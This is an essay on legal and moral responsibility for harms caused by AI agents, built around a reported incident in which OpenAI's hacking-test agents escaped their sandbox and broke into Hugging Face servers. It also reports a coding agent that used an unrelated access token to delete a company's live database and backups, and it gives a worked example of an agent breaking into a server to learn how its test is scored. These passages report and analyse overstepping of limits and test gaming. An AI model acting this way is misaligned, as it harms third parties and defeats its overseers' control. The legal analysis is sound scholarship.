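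*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies, mostly about sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They also held the organisation less responsible and were less likely to find it legally liable. They reacted this way because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced.

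The type of harm probably explains why this result seems to be the opposite of the tsunami result. Much of what people hate about discrimination is the motive, so without one they are much less outraged. A drowned town is just as bad whatever anyone intended. A computer break-in seems closer to the tsunami, because the victim has to rebuild its servers either way, but nobody in these studies judged a break-in.

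*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they did not believe the agents had mental states. Participants also thought punishment would neither deter anyone nor give the agents what they deserved, and did not want to grant them the money or independence that would make legal punishment possible.

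*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. People blamed designers and users more when the outcome seemed more harmful or unfair, but how harmful or unfair it seemed had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system. So even people who are angry at a machine may blame its makers more when the harm seems worse.

How a company or a journalist describes the machine may matter, though. Minjoo Joo, in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), found that people blamed an AI system more when they thought of it as having a humanlike mind. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. This difference matters because the total amount of blame isn't fixed in the real world. A court can hold several parties fully responsible for the same loss.

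Critics of the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in worried about this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents on the message boards as several "civilizations", and critics told him that such language took attention away from OpenAI's lax security. Fortune's article on the dispute accepts their point about accountability but defends the metaphor as a way to help people without technical training understand what happened. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, agrees with the critics. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she calls the story about rogue machines a distraction from the real problem. Joo's results suggest that both sides are partly right, because humanlike language can protect the company when people treat blame as a fixed amount to divide, but it doesn't have to.

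All these experiments used written stories, and most of the machines in them made a single decision. But OpenAI's agents worked for days and wrote notes expressing doubt about whether their actions were allowed. People who read those notes may well see something like intent in them, and may judge the agents more as they would a person.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute. Pearlman cites a JWS Research survey from August, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The question was about AI in general, and the survey came a month before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, so the figures are weak evidence of whom anyone blamed for it.

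### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Philosophers worry that there may be nobody it is fair to blame for some harms. Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and has enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because she fixed the rules it follows. But a machine that learns changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

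Matthias's argument overstates how much a person must know to be blamed. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which servers its agents would enter on 11 July, just as the owner of an unmuzzled dog cannot predict which stranger it will bite. People still readily blame the owner, because she knew what kind of thing might happen and chose to take the dog out. The argument holds for harms of a kind that nobody could have expected, but not for a company that removes an agent's usual restraints, asks it to hack something and then fails to watch it closely.

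John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a different problem, which remains even if strict liability ensures that victims are compensated. When someone suffers a serious harm, people want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. But a robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers often did nothing bad enough to deserve the punishment people want.

Participants in Lima's 2021 study wanted to punish machines but thought it would be pointless, which fits well with the situation Danaher described. He feared that people in this position would look for scapegoats, or lose confidence in the law when it gave them no one to punish. He also saw an opportunity for those who already oppose retribution and would like people to want less of it.

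The engineer who set up the sandbox could easily become the scapegoat here. Delangue spoke kindly of engineers who make mistakes, but he too focused on the engineers. An engineer may have had little say over the schedule, the monitoring budget or the decision to run the test without the usual filters.

### The company as a target for blame

One reply to both arguments is that people should blame the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge its options, and has enough control to choose among them. Companies can meet these conditions even when no single member knows or controls enough to deserve much blame alone.

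OpenAI seems to meet these conditions. It chose to leave safeguards off, had staff whose job was to think about the risks, and controlled the computers the agents ran on. Stone cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees who had warned, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that it was not monitoring its tests properly. If so, the organisation had the information and didn't use it, and the failure was the company's whether or not any one manager was badly at fault.

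The reply also appeals to some officials. According to Insurance Business' *After Medicare breach, US regulator says AI makers should carry the liability* (2026), the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, argued that AI makers should be liable because the agents were carrying out instructions. That reason is doubtful, since OpenAI's hacking agents had disobeyed clear limits on what they could do. But the conclusion can stand without it, because a company can be to blame for releasing an agent that ignores instructions.

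A harder objection is that a company cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and when it pays a fine, the money comes from shareholders and perhaps employees who did nothing wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that punishing a company satisfies the desire for retribution, but a weaker reason not to blame the company. Much of what Australia and Hugging Face wanted from OpenAI was an admission, an explanation and a change in how it worked, and a company can provide all of those. Kwon flew to Sydney and provided some of this in person.

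Altman declined to appear. An apology from his chief strategy officer probably left some of Danaher's gap open for anyone who wanted a particular person to answer for the breach.

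## When prosecutors and regulators need to prove intent

A company can deserve blame for what its AI agents did and still be very hard to convict of hacking. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), covers people who mean to get into a computer. Regulators have an easier task because most can act against a company that was only careless.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

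Most of the Act's main offences require both unauthorised access to a computer and a consequence of that access, such as the loss of private information or damage to data. Each element has its own mental requirement.

| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in and obtaining information | Intent | None |
| Getting in to further a fraud | Knowledge | Intent to defraud |
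| Sending code that damages a computer | None, though the sending must be knowing | Intent to damage |
| Getting in and recklessly causing damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Getting in and causing damage and loss | Intent | None |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran the commands that accessed the servers. But software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to argue that OpenAI accessed the servers through its agents. Courts accept similar arguments about human go-betweens. If a man tricks a child into carrying a watch out of a shop without paying, the man is the thief. Federal law likewise punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. The prosecutor would have trouble proving "willfully", which would mean showing that OpenAI, like the man in the shop, knew what it was arranging.

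One American judge has already treated an AI agent's access to a website as access by the company that built it. Perplexity, an AI company, built an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and the agent continued to do so after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, and Perplexity appealed. The case differs from OpenAI's because Perplexity designed its agent to visit Amazon and knew that Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents away from other people's systems.

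Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove at Hugging Face, where the agents used exposed login details and unreported software flaws. It is harder to prove when an agent already has some access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April, the agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent had broken its written safety rules, but Brinsa points out that the token did permit the deletion.

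In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, however bad his reason for looking. An AI agent that misuses access it was given may therefore fall outside the Act, even if an intruder who did the same damage would be committing a crime.

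A case against OpenAI would probably fail because prosecutors could not prove the required mental state. When Congress wrote the Act, it replaced "knowingly" in an earlier hacking law with "intentionally" to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On the published evidence, nobody at the company intended the access or knew about it while it was going on.

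### Why reckless damage is not enough

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that prosecutors who can't prove intent could turn to the offence of recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk when it tells a very capable model to exploit software, switches off the safeguards and leaves some connection to the internet.

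That may well be reckless, but the offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. Suppose a student breaks into her university's computer to see her marks and wipes the records by typing commands she doesn't understand. She intended to get in, so her recklessness about the records is enough to convict her.

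Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti has compared AI developers to a tiger's owner who doesn't lock the cage. The comparison works well for blame and compensation. But a law against intentionally entering a neighbour's house and recklessly breaking the furniture would not make the tiger's owner guilty, because she never entered the house or meant the tiger to.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases that are less helpful than they first appear. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had expected, crashing machines at universities and military sites. A jury convicted him, although he had not meant to damage anything. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 1991 because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act then required intent only for the unauthorized access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner complained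 that a remote software update had damaged his car, and the court found that he had adequately alleged intent.

Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update on purpose. Both defendants intended the access but did not expect the damage, whereas at Hugging Face the access itself was unexpected.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, makes a better argument. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. He thinks another break-in after the second, third or fourth incident is at least "knowing".

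But knowing that something might happen amounts only to recklessness, because knowledge requires practical certainty. A company that runs agents hundreds of thousands of times might be practically certain that one of them will eventually break in somewhere, which is probably the best version of Kajunju's point. Courts are wary of it, though. The American Law Institute's commentary on intent in civil cases limits substantial certainty to harm to a particular victim or a small group of people in one area. Without that limit, a railway that knows some people will die at its crossings every year would count as killing them intentionally.

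Repetition would matter much more if staff had watched an agent enter a particular site and let it continue. They would then know whose computers it was accessing and that it had no permission, which is close to Perplexity's position with Amazon.

The intent requirement also affects victims. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could argue recklessness or foreseeability. But a victim must first prove a violation, which requires showing that the access was intentional, and the same subsection bars suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Compensation usually doesn't depend on intent, but under the CFAA it mostly does, so a victim of an AI agent would do better to sue on other legal grounds.

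An article in Just Security observes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from criminal charges that require knowing or wilful conduct. This is odd, because an unpredictable agent is more dangerous to release than a predictable one. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) concludes that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

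### How a company acquires a guilty mind

In September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to imagine replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long account of what happened at OpenAI. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it.

He is right, and American law on corporate crime explains why. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it forbade them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, joined an illegal boycott of suppliers against his managers' instructions, and the company was still guilty. If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve their test scores, OpenAI could not have avoided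 criminal liability by showing that it had told them to stay inside the sandbox.

The comparison with a human employee fails because an AI agent cannot commit a crime. A company takes on guilt that its employee already has, but an agent has no guilt to pass on to its developer. This is true even of the agents that wrote down that they were doing something unauthorised. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said that even if an agent does something intentionally, that will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

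A prosecutor could instead combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that the law required. The appeal court approved an instruction telling the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew another part, the bank knew both. The judges worried that a company could otherwise avoid guilt by dividing up its work.

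A court applying this "collective knowledge" idea to OpenAI might combine what several engineers knew. One may have known that the sandbox had a link to the outside, another that earlier models had escaped from their tests, and a third that this model rarely refused a hacking request. Together they would have known that a break-in was a serious risk. But combining their knowledge cannot create an intention to enter Hugging Face if none of them had one. Other courts have been reluctant to go even this far. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' separate pieces of innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind.

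The Supreme Court set the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that something was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to read an agent's logs because everybody is busy doesn't meet this test, but turning off the logs for fear of what they would show might. The reported warnings from OpenAI employees about poor monitoring would matter here, but ignoring a warning that something could go wrong still falls short of believing that it probably is going wrong.

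Ballard Spahr's lawyers advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the approver's name. They think this record could defeat a charge of recklessness. The same record could also prove recklessness if, for example, an engineer wrote that the sandbox might not hold and a manager signed off without changing anything. A prosecutor would then have excellent evidence that the company was aware of the risk.

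Australia's federal Criminal Code has a broader rule, which lets a court find that a company had the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors don't have to find one guilty manager. This could help in the Medicare case, but they would still have to prove that the company had the state of mind the particular crime requires. Under the Code, getting into restricted data is an offence only if the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Evidence of a culture of careless testing would fall well short of showing that the company tolerated hacking.

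Prosecutors can usually prove intent more easily from what people did after an incident. In 2016, hackers stole data about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had nothing to do with the theft, but he arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. Similarly, if an AI system carries out a break-in that no one at the company planned, prosecutors can still examine whether staff deliberately misled the authorities about it.

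### The FBI, the Justice Department and former prosecutors

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, took the narrowest position at a congressional hearing in September. According to Tucker, Patel said the bureau should pursue people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered.

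Patel's standard would spare every major AI company, because none of them builds its models in order to commit crimes. It also leaves out the case that prompted the hearing, in which OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and nobody had stolen or altered them. His remark about criminals who misuse a lawful product is sensible, but it doesn't address the harder case, where the developer was using the product and no criminal was involved.

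Attorney General Todd Blanche made a weaker commitment, saying the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to get into computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues read the order as increasing the risk to companies that test agents with fewer safeguards. But the order cannot change what counts as a crime, so prosecutors still have to prove intentional access.

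Former prosecutors disagree about whether the Justice Department could prosecute companies over their AI agents' break-ins. Michael Zweiback, who led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the department has laws it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then does substantial damage, he said, prosecutors have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies intended the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not turn to the CFAA in its current form.

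Raj and Bailey have the stronger argument about the CFAA. Zweiback is right that prosecutors have discretion, but they can choose only among charges they can prove. His view would be more persuasive if he named an offence that could be proved by reckless testing alone. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) takes a position close to Raj's. It says that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when a rogue agent does it.

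New evidence could change this. An email showing that a manager saw agents enter outside systems and kept the test running would help a prosecutor more than any new theory of AI intent.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

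The FTC has used this power after hacks before. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' card details. Wyndham was a victim and hadn't intended the thefts, but in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue it for poor security. If a company can be held responsible for leaving customers' data open to criminals, it seems natural to hold it responsible when its own software breaks into computers.

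The difficulty would be proving a substantial injury to consumers, because the agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and much of the harm fell on the company itself. The users whose data the agents took could not have avoided the injury, though. OpenAI could correctly argue that testing whether models can hack has real benefits, but those benefits are smaller when the tests run in an insecure sandbox.

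At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the clearest message yet from the Trump administration on who is liable for agents. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that companies had described systems as escaping human control when records showed that the systems had followed instructions.

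The agents at Hugging Face did disobey their instructions. The FTC could concede this and still win an unfairness case, because the case would depend on the harm and whether the benefits outweighed it.

Ferguson used to be more protective of AI developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Brinsa reports that he thought the maker of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. His two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because OpenAI ran the hacking test itself, while Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews.

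On 30 September, a senior FTC official announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls it the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The agency plans to demand documents and compel executives to testify. It also wants evidence from METR, whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That evidence could fill some of the gaps that OpenAI's conditions left in the researchers' report.

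The FTC's greatest weakness is that it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can seek an order telling the company to change, often with outside audits for twenty years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. It can also seek fines when a company breaks one of the agency's trade rules, but it must show that the company knew it was breaking the rule, or that a court can fairly infer that it knew. So the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a company did wrong, but it may have to prove something like knowledge to make the company pay without first obtaining an order.

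A broken promise might be easier to prove than intent. AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, and Trump called them "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether the signers keep them. If a company says publicly that it audits its agents but doesn't, the FTC can call the claim deceptive without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

### State attorneys general

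More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. They could bring cases under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. The letters don't establish fault, but a company that deliberately destroyed records after receiving one would create a new legal problem.

Unlike the FTC, states can often seek a fine for a first offence. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law without proving intent. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer fraud law. Its definition of "wilful" includes violations by companies that should have known their conduct was prohibited, so carelessness can be enough.

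Private groups are also using state law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and has not asked for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

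### Fines in the European Union

European regulators treat intent mainly as a reason for a larger fine. Article 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. When setting the amount, regulators must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, as well as how serious it was, what the company did to limit the damage and whether the company reported it.

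In its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of 5 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how much fault a regulator must prove. Berlin's data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, more than €14 million for storing tenants' data longer than necessary. A Berlin court threw out the case because the authority had not identified anyone at the company who was at fault.

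The Court of Justice rejected that requirement. A regulator can fine a company without naming a guilty employee or showing that managers knew what was going on. This avoids the search for a guilty employee that makes American criminal cases against companies so difficult. But the court still required that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. That includes cases where the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was wrong, whether or not it knew the law.

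A company can therefore argue for a smaller GDPR fine if it did not intend the violation, and for no fine if it was not careless either. An AI company could first dispute that the GDPR's main duties apply to it. Those duties fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and OpenAI could say that nobody there decided to take anyone's data from Hugging Face. A regulator might reply that OpenAI chose the goal and ran the machines. Hugging Face could also face questions about its security, because a company that holds personal data must keep it secure.

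Article 99 of the EU's AI Act similarly lists the "intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors that affect a fine, together with the harm done, the company's safeguards and whether it reported the problem itself. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and less for other breaches. Article 101 matters more for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI. It lets the European Commission fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but only if it proves that they broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

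Neither article makes a break-in an offence. The Commission would have to find that the developer had failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks from its most powerful models. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers ExploitGym because it was planned as a laboratory test. The Commission could argue that the test moved into real-world conditions when the agents reached somebody else's servers, but this is a broad reading of a phrase that lawmakers wrote for planned trials.

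| Authority | What it must show about fault | How intent affects the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors, under the CFAA's access offences | Usually intentional access | Without intent there is usually no crime |
| FTC, for an unfair practice | Nothing about intent | A first fine usually requires an earlier order, or a trade rule and knowledge |
| State attorneys general | Varies by state | Arizona's fines require wilfulness, which includes "should have known" |
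| EU data protection authorities | Intent or negligence | An intentional breach can bring a larger fine |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Intent or negligence | Without either there is no fine |

### Congress and the liability exemption

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI with a letter on 9 September that cited "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). If Hawley can show who detected what, and when, he will give prosecutors much of the evidence they lack. Senators from both parties have sent OpenAI questions (ABC News,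 *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which is a rule of strict liability. The more cautious bill he announced that week would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, joined Hawley in introducing the bill (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

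A recklessness standard would remove the main obstacle in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because a victim would no longer have to prove that anyone meant the agent to gain access. But a careless developer who never thought about the risk would still escape liability, and might therefore have a reason not to think about it.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its scope, the override might remove some of the state rules that attorneys general can now enforce.

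Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The department could stop an agent while it is doing damage, without waiting to learn what anyone intended. Lieu accepts that OpenAI's model acted "with no malice" and finds this more alarming, because somebody could give the next one bad intentions.

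Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told lawmakers in September that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed giving them one. Tucker compares the coming dispute to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But an AI company seeking protection from liability for its own agents' break-ins would be asking for much more, because Section 230 covers words that somebody else wrote.

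An exemption can be partial. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil suits over tools that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers published certain information about those tools. It would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. A similar exemption for AI agents would make state of mind decisive in many claims where it currently matters little, and victims of ordinary carelessness would have to bear their own losses.

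This is separate from the antitrust exemption that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requested so that rival companies could agree to slow down. A company with that exemption could still have to pay for all the damage its agents caused. Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for such an exemption while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

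Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that their priorities include company liability and mandatory independent testing. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and control of the inquiry, but his bill has a Democratic co-sponsor and may do better under the new majority. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has said the government can use existing laws against AI companies.

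## Whose intent counts

Prosecutors would probably fail to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. But the agents spent days working their way in, and some wrote down why. A victim has the same difficulty in any civil claim that requires intent or knowledge, because only the software behaved purposefully and nobody can sue software. Legal writers disagree about whether a court should ignore what the agents were trying to do or treat it as their developer's intent.

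### Three proposals

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do, so a rule that depends on intent could let a company escape liability by using software where it once used staff. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. An objective standard disregards a person's state of mind and compares her conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

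In American defamation law, a politician who sues over a false story must prove that the writer knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to argue about public affairs. A chatbot has no freedom of speech to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin would treat one that invents a bribery conviction for a senator like a badly designed product. In copyright, they would give an AI company a defence if it had done enough to reduce the risk of copying, without a trial over each output.

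This approach works well when a judge or legislature is free to choose the rule, but less well when a statute already contains the word "knowingly". Ayres and Balkin point out that courts sometimes presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which would avoid the problem. But if a court used that presumption freely, a developer who should have foreseen an escape would count as having intended a break-in, and the difference between carelessness and intent would disappear.

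Daniel Gervais and John Nay think courts can keep intent and apply it to what AI agents do. In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that legal intent was never simply a report of what was in someone's head. Their example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia man signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. American law also recognises contracts that "electronic agents" make with no human watching, where the intent comes from the decision to use the software to make deals.

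Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on a list of factors, and then attribute it to a person or company. They infer this "functional intent" from how a system selects actions to reach outcomes, without claiming that the system is conscious. The law firm Jones Walker highlights their distinction between status, which is whether something is a legal person, and attribution, which "can operate without status". Gervais and Nay also ran experiments on whether agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Attribution is hard because what agents do can differ from what people ask for.

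The contract examples apply only partly here. Someone who sets up software to buy things wants it to buy things, so it is fairly reasonable to treat its purchases as hers. OpenAI set up its agents to hack, but wanted them to hack only practice targets inside a sandbox.

The simplest proposal comes from *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post written shortly after OpenAI's admission. Whoever deploys a model would be liable for its acts "as if the company itself took those actions". If a law requires intent, the court would consider whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The law would treat OpenAI as if the company had hacked Hugging Face, in both criminal and civil cases. The post's title is misleading, since a no-fault rule would not require anyone's intent.

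One commenter replied that if his dog bit someone, he should pay for the stitches, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as though he had bitten the victim on purpose. The post's author answered that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. The comparison describes the agents fairly, since they read instructions and divided up work. But it doesn't justify the criminal half of the proposal, because an agent, unlike an employee, has no guilt for the company to share. Another commenter predicted that people who run models at home would each set up a company to take on the criminal risk.

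If lawmakers want a crime to cover this kind of event, they could define it by what people did. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. A jury would then judge whether the release was negligent or reckless, without having to treat the company as if it had broken in itself.

### A test for what an agent intended

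Gervais and Nay's approach and the forum proposal both need a way to establish what an agent intended. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner offered one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, someone intended an outcome if they would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever they did.

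Suppose a man drives to a shop for milk and wears down his tyres a little. He intended to get milk, because he would have stayed at home if a neighbour had already brought him some. The tyre wear was a side effect, since he would still have gone for milk even if his tyres were going to wear down by the same amount whatever he did.

The formal version uses a model of the acts available to the agent, what each act is likely to cause, and how much the agent values the results. Write EU for expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if some other act *a′* would have been at least as good once *O* was guaranteed:

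EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as it would have been under *a*)

An act can have two aims. A man who needs milk and bread will still drive to the shop if only the milk is delivered to his door. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider what he would do if several outcomes were guaranteed together, and count as intended the smallest group that would change his decision. If both milk and bread were delivered, he would stay at home, so he intended to get both.

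In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning and showed how to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour, without having to decide whether these systems have experiences.

Suppose an agent breaks into a server to learn how its test is scored. The information is worth 10 to the agent, and the effort of breaking in subtracts 1. These numbers are invented, but the result is the same whenever the information is worth more than the effort.

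| What would happen anyway | Value of breaking in | Value of not breaking in | The agent's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | Breaks in | This is the actual case |
| It learns how the test is scored | 9 | 10 | Does not break in | It intended to get the information |
| It has access to the server | 9 | 10 | Does not break in | It intended to get access |
| The server's owner suffers damage | 9 | 0 | Breaks in | The damage was a side effect |

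The agent wants access only as a means to the information, but people intend their means as well as their ends. A burglar who smashes a window to reach some jewellery intends to smash the window, even if he has nothing against the homeowner and would have been happy to find the door open.

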